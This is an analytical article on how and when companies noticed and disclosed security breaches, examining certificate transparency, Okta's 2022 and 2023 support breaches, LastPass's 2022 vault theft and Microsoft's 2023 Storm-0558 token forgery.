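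2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the entry, normally within 24 hours.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that arrives without enough of these promises.
4. Website owners, or services working for them, search the logs for certificates they did not order.

The logs are built so that nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. A log computes a short fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, which it signs. Any change to an old entry would change that final fingerprint. To prove that a certificate is among a million entries, the log needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints, because each round of pairing halves their number and 2²⁰ is about a million.

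Chrome has required such promises for all newly issued public website certificates since 2018. Had this requirement been in force on 10 July, Chrome would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's certificate unless it was logged, and logging would have made it visible to Google within about a day instead of 49 days later.

The system does not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and it helps only if somebody is watching the logs. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, which is one reason browsers require promises from more than one log. The logs contain only certificates, so they would not reveal that an intruder had copied an authority's customer files.

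## Why did Okta's customers hear late in 2022 and find the breach first in 2023?

The login company Okta suffered two breaches in under two years, both through customer support. In January 2022 an intruder took control of a computer at Sitel, a contractor that handled support requests for Okta. Customers heard nothing for two months, because Okta left the investigation to Sitel and did not press for results. In autumn 2023 an intruder copied files from Okta's own support system. Customers noticed and reported the resulting attacks, but Okta at first looked for the cause on the customers' side.

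### How the news passed through Sitel

Okta caught part of the 2022 attack quickly. According to the timeline Okta (2022) later published, its security team received an alert late on 20 January that somebody had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account from an unfamiliar location. The attempt to get in failed because the engineer did not approve the second login check. Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert and sent Sitel its technical clues the next day.

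The extortion group Lapsus$ had been in Sitel's network since 16 January. It did not need to log in to Okta's support tools because it gained remote control of an engineer's computer that was already logged in. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop left open in a coffee shop.

| Date (2022) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Sitel hires a forensic firm | |
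| 28 February | The firm finishes its analysis | 38 |
| 10 March | The firm dates its report to Sitel | 10 |
| 17 March | Okta receives a summary from Sitel | 7 |
| 22 March | Lapsus$ publishes screenshots; Okta receives the full report nine hours later | 5 |

Okta said it was "greatly disappointed" by the wait. But according to Sitel Group's *Response Regarding the Lapsus$ Breach* (2022), Sitel notified clients who might be affected on 21 January and stayed in regular contact with them. Sitel did not name Okta, citing confidentiality. Both accounts can be true if Sitel's messages contained little detail. As the paying client, Okta could have asked for more, and it had the summary for five days before the screenshots appeared. It later conceded that it should have understood the summary sooner.

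Customers had no warning for 65 days after the intruder entered Sitel's network. If Okta recognised the breach on 20 January, when it classed the alert as a security incident, it took four days to notice the breach and another 61 to tell customers. If it recognised the breach only on 22 March, when it connected the screenshots with the January alert, it took 65 days to notice and told customers the same day. The later date fits Okta's claim that it had not understood the risk, but it makes Okta's disclosure look prompt because Okta had asked so few questions.

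### From "contained" to 366 customers

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Okta for its own staff, learned of the breach from a tweet. One screenshot showed a Cloudflare employee's email address and a window from which the intruder could have started a password reset. Cloudflare asked Okta for details within an hour (Cloudflare, 2022). Without waiting for an answer, it made all 144 employees who had changed a password or login device since 1 December reset their passwords. Almost four hours after Cloudflare asked, Okta replied that it had found no sign of malicious activity in its support console for Cloudflare.

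Cloudflare could search that far back because it copied Okta's logs into its own storage every five minutes. Okta's dashboard showed only the last 90 days. If Lapsus$ had waited another month to post its screenshots, customers who relied on the dashboard could no longer have seen the entries from the intrusion. Cloudflare also compared the logs with the password-reset messages in its email system, since it was unsure how far to trust the logs of a breached company.

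Okta's public account changed several times in little more than a day. Early on 22 March, its chief executive, Todd McKinnon, tweeted that in January Okta had detected "an attempt to compromise the account" of a contractor's support engineer, and that the contractor had "investigated and contained" the matter (CyberScoop, *Cyber company Okta is latest potential victim cited by Lapsus$ hackers*, 2022). Later that morning, Okta's chief security officer called the attempt "unsuccessful" (Bradbury, *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims*, 2022). He wrote that the Okta service "has not been breached" and that customers did not need to do anything. Further down, he acknowledged that an attacker had access to an engineer's laptop for five days.

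That evening, 16 hours after McKinnon's first statement, Okta (2022) announced that the breach might have affected about 2.5% of its customers and that the intruder might have viewed or acted on their data. The next morning, it put the number at up to 366 customers.

McKinnon's tweets described the failed login accurately, and Okta did not yet have Sitel's full report when he wrote them. Bradbury's statement is harder to defend because the full report had arrived at about 5:30 that morning, Pacific time, and "unsuccessful" was true only of the one attempt that Okta had spotted. The phrase "the Okta service" also left out the support tools, through which Sitel's engineers could start password resets for customers' users. The engineers could not choose the new passwords, so an intruder would also have needed access to the user's email, which made the breach less dangerous but did not make the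 attack unsuccessful.

On 25 March Okta apologised, saying it "made a mistake" and should have "more actively and forcefully compelled information from Sitel", according to The Record's *Okta apologizes for waiting two months to notify customers of Lapsus$ breach*. Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) now uses the phrase "made an error" instead. Okta said that in January it knew only of a failed account takeover and that Sitel had decided to hire investigators, and that it would have decided differently with all the facts. Some critics doubted that Okta would ever have told customers if Lapsus$ had kept quiet.

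### What the worst-case figure was worth

Okta got the figure of 366 by counting every customer whose tenant (its separate area of Okta's service) any Sitel engineer had opened with the main support tool between 16 and 21 January. The count therefore included every customer whose tenant Sitel had opened this way for ordinary support work.

Okta then hired a forensic firm of its own, which found much less damage. The intruder had controlled one computer for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January and had opened two customers' tenants. According to Okta, the intruder also saw some information in its internal chat and task-tracking software, but could not change any settings, reset any passwords or log in directly to any Okta account.

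The maximum was thus 183 times the final count, and 364 customers had reason to search for an intruder who had never accessed their tenants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that Okta's shares fell 10.4% on the day the company explained the figure. A company that expects such a reaction may prefer to wait until it has a smaller number to disclose. But the fall also followed a day of shifting statements, and investors might have reacted less if Okta had begun with the maximum and then lowered it.

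Okta was right to publish the figure. It called the number a maximum, explained how it had counted, and gave each of the 366 customers a record of what Sitel's engineers had done in their tenant so that they could check it. A customer who prepares for a worst case that turns out to be wrong loses some working time, but one who relies on a low estimate that later rises may have left an intruder undisturbed. Providers can't issue such warnings after every failed login, or customers will stop reading them, but they have good reason to issue one when a contractor has called in forensic investigators.

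Okta could also have produced the figure much sooner. In March it went through more than 125,000 entries in its own logs in about a day. The five-day window came from Sitel's investigators, but in late January Okta could have chosen a cautious start date and counted from there. It needed the investigators to find out what the intruder had done, but its own logs were enough to identify the customers who might be at risk.

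After the breach, Okta dropped Sitel and promised to tell customers about security problems faster. It also decided to directly manage all contractors' devices that can access its support tools, so that it would no longer depend on a contractor to investigate, but the next intruder got in through an Okta employee.

### How support files came to contain live logins

When a customer has trouble with a website, Okta's support staff may ask for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site. The file can contain live session tokens, which let anyone who copies them act as the user who recorded it. Users who send these files are often administrators, who can create accounts and change security settings for their whole company. Okta recommended that customers remove the tokens themselves before sharing a file.

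*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) explains that the intruder reached these files through a service account, one meant for software rather than a person, which had permission to view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that Google account. Okta thought the intruder had most likely broken into the employee's Google account or personal device. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, the intruder used the service account to open files from 134 customers, and used tokens from those files to take over sessions at five of them.

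### What customers knew before Okta did

| Date (2023) | Customers | Okta |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 1Password reports suspicious activity | Suspects malware or phishing at 1Password |
| 2 October | BeyondTrust reports an attack | Does not believe its own systems are the source |
| 12 October | A third customer reports suspicious activity | Has not found the intruder |
| 13 October | BeyondTrust supplies an internet address the intruder used | Has logs to search for it |
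| 16 October | | Finds the service account |
| 17 October | | Disables the account; cancels the tokens it knows about |
| 18 October | Cloudflare detects an attack and contacts Okta | Warns a fourth customer; finds a gap in its logs |
| 19 October | | Cancels more tokens; alerts all customers |

1Password, which makes a password manager, noticed the intruder by luck. On 29 September a member of its IT team received an unexpected email saying they had requested a list of administrators, according to HKCERT's *1Password discloses security incident linked to Okta breach* (2023). 1Password's technology chief, Canahuati, wrote in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (2023) that the company stopped the activity immediately and found no compromise of user data. Okta's security team met 1Password on four consecutive days, but Okta's logs seemed to show that nobody had opened 1Password's HAR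 file until after the attack. 1Password relied on Okta's assurance and focused on its own employee, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach*.

BeyondTrust, a security company, had better evidence. BeyondTrust (2023) reported that an attacker used an administrator's session from an address in Malaysia within 30 minutes of the administrator sending Okta a HAR file. BeyondTrust allowed access to the administration website only from company-managed devices, which kept the attacker out. The attacker then sent commands through Okta's API, which that rule did not cover, and created an account named "svc_network_backup" to resemble the company's real service accounts. BeyondTrust disabled the account before the attacker could use it.

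By the next day, BeyondTrust had concluded that the leak was probably at Okta. The administrator logged in with a hardware-backed check that fake login pages cannot easily defeat, so phishing was unlikely. A search of the administrator's machines found no intruder. That left the HAR file, which staff created only in exceptional circumstances and had just sent to Okta.

BeyondTrust asked Okta's support staff on 3 October to pass its warning to the security team. According to Bradbury's timeline, Okta's security team met 1Password and BeyondTrust "multiple times" between 2 and 11 October, but BeyondTrust's timeline lists no call with that team before 11 October. On calls on 11 and 13 October, BeyondTrust explained why it thought Okta had been breached. Okta did not confirm the breach until 19 October. Its deputy security chief, Charlotte Wylie, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that Okta had initially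 believed the alert did not result from a breach in its own systems.

Okta's first guess, that phishing or malware had caused the 1Password incident, was reasonable because both are common and one stolen session is little evidence of where the thief got it. Okta should have reconsidered after the second report, because two security-minded companies had then reported attacks on administrators' sessions within four days, and both had recently sent Okta a HAR file. Comparing the two cases, instead of treating each as a separate customer's problem, would have given an investigator a strong reason to suspect the support system. A few months earlier, customers had also been the first to find Microsoft's breach.

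### Why Okta's search missed the downloads

Okta's investigators examined its logs but did not see the intruder's downloads for 14 days, because they started from the support cases and looked at the log entries linked to them. The support system recorded an event tied to a file when a user opened a case and then viewed the file attached to it. The intruder instead went directly to the system's "Files" tab, so the system recorded a different type of event with a different record number.

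On 16 October, Okta tried another search, this time for everything that had come from the internet address BeyondTrust had supplied, and found the service account and its downloads. The two types of log entry probably also explain why 1Password's file had seemed untouched before the attack. Okta had found no entries in one part of the log and taken that as evidence that nobody had opened the file. According to TechTarget's *Okta breach led to hijacked sessions for 5 customers*, Okta later set up alerts for both types.

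A second gap delayed the response further. On 17 October Okta disabled the service account, listed the stolen files and cancelled the tokens inside them. The next day it discovered that its copy of the logs did not cover the intruder's final hours of access. Okta searched again, found more stolen files and cancelled the tokens in those on 19 October.

Cloudflare seems to have been a victim of this gap. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) wrote in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that an attacker used a token from a Cloudflare support ticket on 18 October and took over two employee accounts. Cloudflare detected this more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. Zaman and colleagues concluded that the intruder still had access to Okta's support system on 18 October, whereas Okta said it had cut off that access the day before. Both companies' evidence is consistent if the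 intruder copied Cloudflare's file during the hours missing from the log, because the token would still have worked after Okta closed the service account. In that case, Okta could have prevented the attack on Cloudflare by finding the service account even a day or two earlier.

Okta took 19 days to notice the intruder, from 28 September to 17 October. It then told customers quickly, warning one the next day and the rest a day later. 1Password had taken only one day to notice that something was wrong.

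### From 134 customers to nearly everyone

On 20 October, Bradbury (2023), in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, told customers who had not heard from Okta that there was "no impact to your Okta environment or your support tickets". Wylie spoke of a "very, very small subset" of more than 18,000 customers. A spokesperson later said about 170 customers had been notified, and on 3 November Okta said the intruder had accessed files belonging to 134 customers, or less than 1%.

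Almost four weeks later, on 29 November, Bradbury (2023) disclosed in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that the intruder had also downloaded a list of everyone who used the support system. The list covered all customers of Okta's two main product lines except those in certain high-security US government environments, which had a separate support system. The intruder had created the list on 28 September, the first known day of the breach.

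Okta missed part of what the intruder had taken because, during the first investigation, staff recreated the intruder's reports with the standard filters on and got a shorter list. In November they noticed that the intruder's file was larger than theirs. When they removed the filters, their version was much closer to the size in Okta's security records. Okta could have found the mismatch in October, but this looks like an honest mistake. Okta found it by rechecking its own work after publishing what most readers would have taken for a final account.

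Okta gave its full account of the breach 41 days after its general warning on 19 October. It later announced that Stroz Friedberg, a forensic firm it had hired, had found no further malicious activity. Okta made the firm's report available only to customers and partners, so the public can't check how far the firm's evidence went beyond Okta's own logs.

### How much the two kinds of data mattered

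The November correction raised the number of affected customers about a hundredfold, but the harm did not grow in proportion, because the number of customers with stolen files remained 134. Those files were the serious loss, since a live token in one could let the thief into a customer's systems at once. But Okta could cancel a token as soon as it knew which file the thief had taken.

The list was useful for phishing because it identified people likely to control their companies' logins, but it gave the intruder no direct access. For 99.6% of the people on it, the only contact details were a name and an email address, according to Okta's post, although KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported nearly 97% on the day. One of that site's readers objected that anyone could find the same names on LinkedIn, but the intruder had them already collected in one list. Many were Okta administrators, and about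 6% of customers, more than 1,000 companies, did not require a second login check for administrators. Those companies needed to tighten their login rules because the leaked names could not be cancelled, and they heard about the list two months after the intruder had downloaded it.

Stolen logins could also cause harm long after the warning. Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials after the October attack but missed one token and three service accounts, which it wrongly believed were unused. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas described in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* how an attacker began trying these on 14 November, got into Cloudflare's internal wiki and task tracker, and gathered 76 source code repositories, which Cloudflare treated as stolen. Cloudflare found no effect on its customers' data, but it replaced more than 5,000 credentials and made the repair its top engineering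 priority for over a month. It accepted the blame for missing the original four. Okta told TechRadar, in *Cloudflare hacked*, that it had advised customers on 19 October to replace their credentials.

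## How did LastPass's account of its 2022 breach change?

LastPass, like Okta in 2023, published its findings and later discovered that the intruder had taken much more than it had reported. In August and September 2022 it told customers that the intruder had copied source code but no customer data. In December it disclosed that the intruder had also copied customers' password vaults. In March 2023 it added that the intruder had secrets that made some companies' vaults easier to open. The UK regulator's *Penalty Notice* (ICO, 2025) gives the fullest account of the breach, drawing on three years of letters from LastPass's lawyers.

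### How the intruder got the keys

LastPass ran its service from its own data centres but kept backups of its customer database in Amazon's cloud. An intruder needed an access key to download the backups and a storage key to decrypt them. LastPass kept the storage key encrypted, so the intruder also needed a third key to decrypt it.

In August 2022 an intruder took over a software developer's company laptop and copied 14 of LastPass's roughly 200 source code repositories. The stolen files included the encrypted storage key. On 11 August Amazon's monitoring tool raised an alert because the developer's account had tried to run commands it had no permission to use. LastPass opened a formal investigation the next day.

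On the same day, 12 August, an intruder broke into the home computer of a senior engineer, one of only four employees whose work vaults contained the third key. The computer ran a version of Plex, a media streaming program, that had a known flaw. The intruder installed software that recorded keystrokes, used it to capture the engineer's master password, and got past the second login check with a stolen cookie that marked the device as trusted. The engineer had linked a personal LastPass account to the work account, so the same master password opened both. The ICO had no proof that the same person or group carried out both break-ins, but LastPass concluded that the second attack used information from the first.

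LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August, but the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's work vault on 20 August and so probably obtained the new keys.

### The intruder's actions and LastPass's statements

| Date | The intruder | What LastPass told customers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2022 | Triggers an alert in the development system | |
| 12 August | Breaks into the engineer's home computer | |
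| 20 August | Exports the engineer's work vault | |
| 25 August | Has the keys to the backups | A thief took source code; customers need do nothing |
| 15 September | Is copying the backups | The investigation is complete; customers' data is safe |
| 22 September | Finishes copying | |
| 26 October | Last known activity | |
| 30 November | Has had the vaults for over two months | Someone gained access to "certain elements" of customers' information |
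| 22 December | Can guess master passwords without LastPass seeing | The thief copied the vaults; users with default settings need do nothing |
| 1 March 2023 | | The thief also took login-code seeds and part of the key to some business vaults |

Two regulators give different dates for the copying. The ICO, citing Amazon's logs, puts it between 19 August and 22 September. Alberta OIPC's *P2023-ND-014* (2023), a notice from the Canadian province's privacy regulator, gives 8 to 22 September. The notice quotes a LastPass statement listing five stolen pieces of the database, dated from 20 August to 16 September. None of those five existed on 19 August, so the ICO's start date may refer to other files or to the intruder's first use of the keys.

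Both ranges include 15 September, the day LastPass announced that its investigation was complete. The intruder must have copied the newest of the five pieces after that announcement. The intruder may therefore also have copied the vaults of some people who joined LastPass in early September, after its first statement.

### What LastPass could have known on 15 September

On 15 September, LastPass's chief executive wrote in *Notice of Recent Security Incident* (Toubba, 2022) that the intruder had been active for four days in August and that there was "no evidence that this incident involved any access to customer data". This was true of the laptop break-in, the only one LastPass knew about at the time. In the second break-in, the intruder used the engineer's credentials and imitated the engineer's normal work, and Amazon's tool raised no alert until October. This part of the statement looks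 like an honest early error.

LastPass's omissions are harder to excuse. By then it had inventoried the stolen credentials, and it believed the storage key was safe only because the key needed to decrypt it was kept elsewhere. Yet its August and September statements mentioned only source code and technical information, so customers had no way to know that a thief had an encrypted key to their backups.

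The September statement was also more confident than the evidence justified. According to the ICO, the intruder had tampered with evidence on the laptop, and a scheduled system upgrade happened at the same time. As a result, LastPass could not establish how the intruder had got in or everything the intruder had done. Toubba acknowledged that the method of entry was unknown, but he did not say that LastPass's knowledge of the intruder's actions was incomplete, and he assured customers that "your personal data and passwords are safe in our care".

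LastPass could have checked the four vaults that held the missing key. It later determined that an outsider had opened one of them on 19, 20 and 22 August, so some record of those logins must have survived. A check in early September might have exposed the intruder before the copying finished. LastPass had no sign then that anyone had attacked the four engineers, but it knew that a thief with the encrypted storage key would have a reason to attack them.

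LastPass eventually replaced the storage key as part of a six-week rebuild after the first break-in. Replacing it may have ended the copying on 22 September, though the ICO does not connect the two.

### How Amazon's alerts went astray

On 15 October Amazon's tool raised an alert because an account was attempting actions outside its normal pattern. LastPass's monitoring centre could not confirm that the activity was legitimate, so it followed its standard procedure and emailed the "AWS-LastPass" mailing list.

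LastPass had split from its sister company, GoTo, at the end of 2021, but the list of alert recipients still consisted almost entirely of GoTo's cloud staff. The only LastPass employee on it was a director of software engineering. The ICO found that the recipients were confused about who should investigate. A second alert followed on 22 October, and the intruder stayed active for four more days. LastPass's security operations team learned of the alerts on 2 November, 18 days after the first.

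In August, the monitoring centre asked for help through three mailing lists, and a formal investigation began within a day. LastPass therefore had people who could respond, but the October message did not reach them. LastPass later added its wider security team to the list.

The lost 18 days delayed the warning to customers. If the investigation had started on 15 October and taken just as long, customers would have learned about the stolen vaults in early December instead of on 22 December. An earlier start would not have prevented the theft, because the intruder had finished copying the vaults 23 days before the October alert.

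LastPass's users depended on it to notice a theft, and LastPass depended partly on alerts and records from Amazon, its cloud provider. Amazon's alerts came only after the vaults had been copied, because a thief who has valid keys and behaves like their owner is hard to tell from the owner. LastPass then needed more information from Amazon to confirm the copying. It received this on 15 December, 43 days after its security team had learned of the alerts.

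LastPass also dated its discovery late. On 30 November it told the ICO that it had "detected unusual activity" on 27 November. By then, 43 days had passed since its monitoring centre received the first alert, and its security team had known for 25 days. On 27 November, its investigators concluded that the intruder might have reached personal data. The regulator counted the 72-hour reporting deadline from that day and found the report on time.

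| Date taken as recognition | Noticing delay, from 12 August | Notice delay, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October: first alert | 64 days | 46 days |
| 2 November: security team learns of the alerts | 82 days | 28 days |
| 27 November: investigators suspect a loss of personal data | 107 days | 3 days |

The fairest choice is 2 November, when the alerts reached the team responsible for acting on them, although that team still had to establish what had happened. Whichever date is used, customers waited 110 days for a warning. The full account came 91 days later, on 1 March 2023.

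### Telling customers to do nothing

LastPass's November statement said that customers' passwords "remain safely encrypted". LastPass had not yet confirmed that anyone had copied the vaults, and the statement did not mention the possibility. Other organisations passed the message on. The University of Edinburgh's *LastPass Security Incident November/December 2022* told users that the university had "not been informed of any actions required".

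Toubba (2022) disclosed the theft of the vaults on 22 December in *12-22-2022*. The passwords, usernames and notes in them were encrypted, but the website addresses were not. He wrote that guessing a master password would take "millions of years" if the customer used the default settings, and that "there are no recommended actions that you need to take at this time". In the next paragraph, he advised customers with weaker settings to consider changing the passwords stored in their vaults.

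A vault is only as safe as its master password and the settings used to turn that password into a key. The customer's device puts the password through a hash function many times, and the result is the key that encrypts the vault. In 2022 the default was 100,100 rounds. A thief has to repeat all of them for every guess, so the time needed to try every possible password is:

time = possible passwords × rounds per guess ÷ rounds the thief can compute per second

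Suppose a thief would need a million years to try every password of 12 random lowercase letters at the default setting of 100,100 rounds. Passwords of eight letters have 26⁴, or about 457,000, times fewer possibilities. If the account also uses only 5,000 rounds, each guess takes a twentieth of the time. Together these changes reduce the million years to about 40 days. People who choose words or names are even less safe, since thieves try those first.

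Some customers did have such settings. LastPass had required 12-character master passwords since 2018 but did not force existing customers to replace shorter ones. A security researcher found that his old test account still had an eight-character password and 5,000 rounds, and reported that some accounts used a single round. He called the December statement highly misleading about how much protection encryption gave.

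The criticism is fair, even though LastPass warned about weaker settings. A customer who had joined years earlier and never changed anything would naturally assume they had the default settings. These long-standing customers were among those most at risk, yet they could easily conclude from the statement that they were safe. LastPass gave them a way to check their number of rounds, but it could have contacted them directly. It had already contacted fewer than 3% of its business customers with advice based on how their accounts were set up.

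Customers also needed to know that a new master password or a higher number of rounds would protect the live account but not the stolen copy, which the thief could still try to open by guessing the old master password. The effective remedy was to change the passwords stored in the vault.

Outside security teams gave stronger advice. UCLA's *12/22/22* (2022) told all LastPass users at the university to change their master passwords, however complex, and to replace stored secrets according to risk. WA SOC's *20221223001 Lastpass breach update* (2022), from the Western Australian government's security team, began with the more useful recommendation, which was to immediately change stored passwords for accounts with special access rights.

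LastPass had some reason not to tell every user to replace every password. The stolen data covered more than 25 million users, and one person may have hundreds. But LastPass could have told users to start with their email, banking and cryptocurrency accounts, which would have taken most people an hour or two. This was more urgent because the stolen website addresses were unencrypted, so a thief could use them to find customers of cryptocurrency exchanges and concentrate on those vaults.

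### The correction for business customers

Some companies let employees open their vaults through the company's own login service, so these employees have no master password to remember. Instead, LastPass's software combines two or more random secrets into a hidden master password. In December, Toubba told these companies that the intruder did not have the secrets and that the companies did not "need to take any additional actions".

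This advice stood for 69 days. On 1 March, Toubba (2023), in *03-01-2023*, listed one of the secrets, K2, among the stolen data. K2 had been in a separate encrypted backup, but the intruder had also stolen the key to that backup. Security researchers pointed out that everyone in a company shared the other secret, K1, and that any employee could extract it. An intruder who took over one employee's computer could therefore have opened all of the company's stolen vaults without guessing any passwords.

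LastPass may not have known in December that K2 had been taken, because it was still analysing what the intruder had accessed. In that case, it should have told these companies that it did not yet know whether they needed to act.

The March statement was much better. In it, LastPass revealed that the intruder had taken the seeds for its own login-code app, the same kind of secret that RSA had refused to name in 2011. The statement also linked to separate instructions for consumers and businesses. MIT noted that LastPass now recommended at least 600,000 rounds, up from 310,000.

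Toubba accepted the criticism of LastPass's earlier communication and said the long investigation had left the company with "difficult trade-offs". He also wrote that no defect in a LastPass product had caused either break-in, which is true only in a narrow sense. LastPass had promoted the linking of work and personal accounts to business customers since 2019, and the ICO ruled that the company broke data protection law by letting its own senior staff use this feature.

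### Did the thieves open any vaults?

Some researchers think the breach led to cryptocurrency thefts. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that Taylor Monahan, of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, and other researchers had linked thefts from more than 150 people since late December 2022. Many victims were security-conscious people in the technology industry, and some lost six-figure sums. LastPass customers often stored seed phrases, the lists of words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet, in their vaults. Anyone who has the phrase can take the money unless the owner first moves it to a new wallet.

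In December 2025 the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs traced about $35 million in stolen cryptocurrency to cracked LastPass vaults. TechRadar's *Historic LastPass breach enabling cryptocurrency theft, investigation reveals* reported that earlier MetaMask findings suggested a total closer to $100 million. According to The Hacker News (2025), TRM Labs found signs that the same people controlled the money before and after it went through mixing services, which pool many users' funds to hide their origin. The thieves then repeatedly cashed out through Russian exchanges.

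The ICO saw no evidence that the intruder had read any vault data in unencrypted form, or that UK customers had suffered material harm. It therefore excluded the theft of 1.2 million UK customers' vaults when it assessed the seriousness of LastPass's failings, which it rated "low". It fined LastPass £1,228,283, less than half the £2.7 million it had first proposed. In announcing the fine, the ICO (2025) went further and said that LastPass's encryption system "ensures customer passwords and vaults are not decrypted".

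The announcement overstated the protection offered by the encryption, which could not stop the thief from guessing master passwords. Guessing happens on the thief's own machines and leaves no trace in LastPass's logs, so the regulator would probably have found no evidence of it in the company's records even if it had happened. The regulator's penalty notice relies heavily on information from LastPass and does not discuss the cryptocurrency thefts.

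The researchers' evidence is circumstantial too, because thieves could have obtained the victims' seed phrases in other ways. But that becomes less likely as more victims turn out to have stored their phrases in LastPass, and two teams reached similar conclusions. The thieves probably opened some vaults, but the number is unknown, and the totals for stolen money are rough estimates.

LastPass has since agreed to pay for some of these losses. In December 2025 it settled a US lawsuit for at least $8.2 million, plus up to $16.25 million to reimburse stolen cryptocurrency, subject to court approval. Bloomberg Government's *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement* (2025) reported that the company denied wrongdoing and disputed the plaintiffs' account of the breach. *Canadians have days left to claim up to $500* (Silvestre, 2026) reported that a Canadian court had approved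 a separate settlement of US$3 million and that customers had until 23 June 2026 to claim.

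## What did Microsoft miss in 2023, and why did a wrong explanation stand for six months?

Microsoft learned that intruders were forging its login tokens only when a customer, the US State Department, reported odd activity in its email on 16 June 2023. That September, Microsoft published a mistaken account of how the intruders had probably obtained the signing key, and it did not correct it publicly for 188 days. It had admitted the error to government investigators more than three months before it told customers, whereas LastPass may not have known that its advice to business customers was wrong.

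### How a consumer key opened business mailboxes

Microsoft runs one login system for consumers and another for companies and governments, each with its own signing keys. Microsoft (2023) explained in a post on 14 July that the signing key is private and that the mail service checks each token's signature with a matching public key.

The intruders, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and believes to be based in China, had a consumer key from 2016. It should not have worked on business mailboxes at all. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) and the Cyber Safety Review Board, it did so because of mistakes over several years:

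1. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both login systems in one list, because customers wanted applications that worked with both. Applications now had to check which system a key belonged to, but Microsoft's software library for checking signatures did not do this automatically.
2. In 2021 Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys, which staff did by hand, after a major outage linked to that work. The 2016 key, due to retire that March, stayed valid, and no alarm warned anyone about its age.
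3. In 2022 the mail system started using the shared list. Its developers assumed that the library made every necessary check, so business mailboxes began accepting tokens signed with a consumer key.
4. In 2023 Storm-0558 signed tokens in the names of people whose mail it wanted to read. Another flaw let it trade in one token for a new one and so keep its access.

The mail service also did not check whether Microsoft had issued the token. Google had added such a check, where possible, after hackers attacked it and more than 20 other companies in 2009. Google gives each credential a unique number and records it in a database. The Board found that other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked, and that an alarm for forged tokens would probably have let Microsoft stop or detect the intrusion without a customer's help.

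Storm-0558 read the email of the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The other victims included three think tanks and four foreign government bodies.

Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded in July 2023 that the key could sign tokens for many other types of application besides email. Microsoft said it had seen the group use the key only on its mail services, and the Board did not report any other use.

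### The State Department's alarm

State Department analysts first saw unusual access to the department's email on 15 June. The next day, a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule searched MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. After three years of dealing with suspicious access, the analysts had a list of the applications that normally opened the department's mail, and they had set the rule to flag anything unusual. In a joint advisory, the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI wrote that this log can reveal intrusions that are otherwise hard to detect (CISA and FBI, 2023).

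The alerts could have had an innocent cause, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The analysts investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on Friday 16 June, at the start of a holiday weekend. By Monday they knew that an intruder had entered six accounts, including those of staff preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing. They later found seven more compromised accounts.

Few other customers could have done this. Microsoft provided the log only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. The log was also so large that few organisations studied it in detail, and the Board thought smaller ones would struggle to do so.

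Microsoft first assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens, probably with malware on the customer's devices. This was a reasonable guess because Storm-0558 had stolen tokens before, but Microsoft, like Okta a few months later, therefore began by looking for the cause on the customer's side. Over the next ten days, its analysts found that the intruders' sessions did not match any tokens in Microsoft's own login records, which meant that someone else had made the tokens.

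| Date (2023) | Event | Days since first known access |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Storm-0558 enters a mailbox, by Microsoft's account | 0 |
| 6 June | The group enters the Commerce Department's mail | 22 |
| 16 June | The State Department contacts Microsoft | 32 |
| 19 June | Microsoft warns a British organisation | 35 |
| 23 June | Microsoft warns the Commerce Department | 39 |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers that the group is using its signing key | 42 |
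| 27 June | Microsoft blocks the forged tokens in business mail | 43 |
| 11 July | Microsoft tells the public | 57 |

The best date for Microsoft's recognition of the breach is 26 June, because until then it thought the weakness was on its customers' devices. That gives a noticing delay of 42 days and no notice delay, since Microsoft had told some victims about the intruder before it knew that its own key was the cause. Dating recognition to the State Department's call instead gives a noticing delay of 32 days and a notice delay of three days. Either way, Microsoft's first warning came 35 days after the first known access, and most victims waited longer.

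The Board's timeline lists the key as disabled on 24 June, two days before Microsoft discovered the key's role. Microsoft's own post gives the date as 27 June, which is more plausible. If that date is right, the group could keep reading business mail for 11 days after the State Department raised the alarm.

The key was old, and no Microsoft system still signed tokens with it, so any token carrying its signature was a forgery. Once Microsoft had identified the key, it could search its own logs for that signature and find victims who had not noticed the breach.

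### Why most victims could not check the past

When Microsoft found a victim without the premium licence, it switched on the detailed log, but the log recorded only activity from then on. Microsoft had not collected the earlier entries for these customers, so it had none to give them.

The Commerce Department was in this position when it heard from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft said that some of its information came from internal logs, and the department asked to see them to assess the damage itself. It received parts of its audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for, which was not enough for a complete assessment. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre could not verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims did not have the detailed log either.

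CISA recreated the group's method of downloading email and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Only customers who had paid for that log before the intrusion could therefore find evidence of the thefts. Microsoft had stopped charging extra for such detailed logs by the time the Board reported, and the Board urged other providers to do the same.

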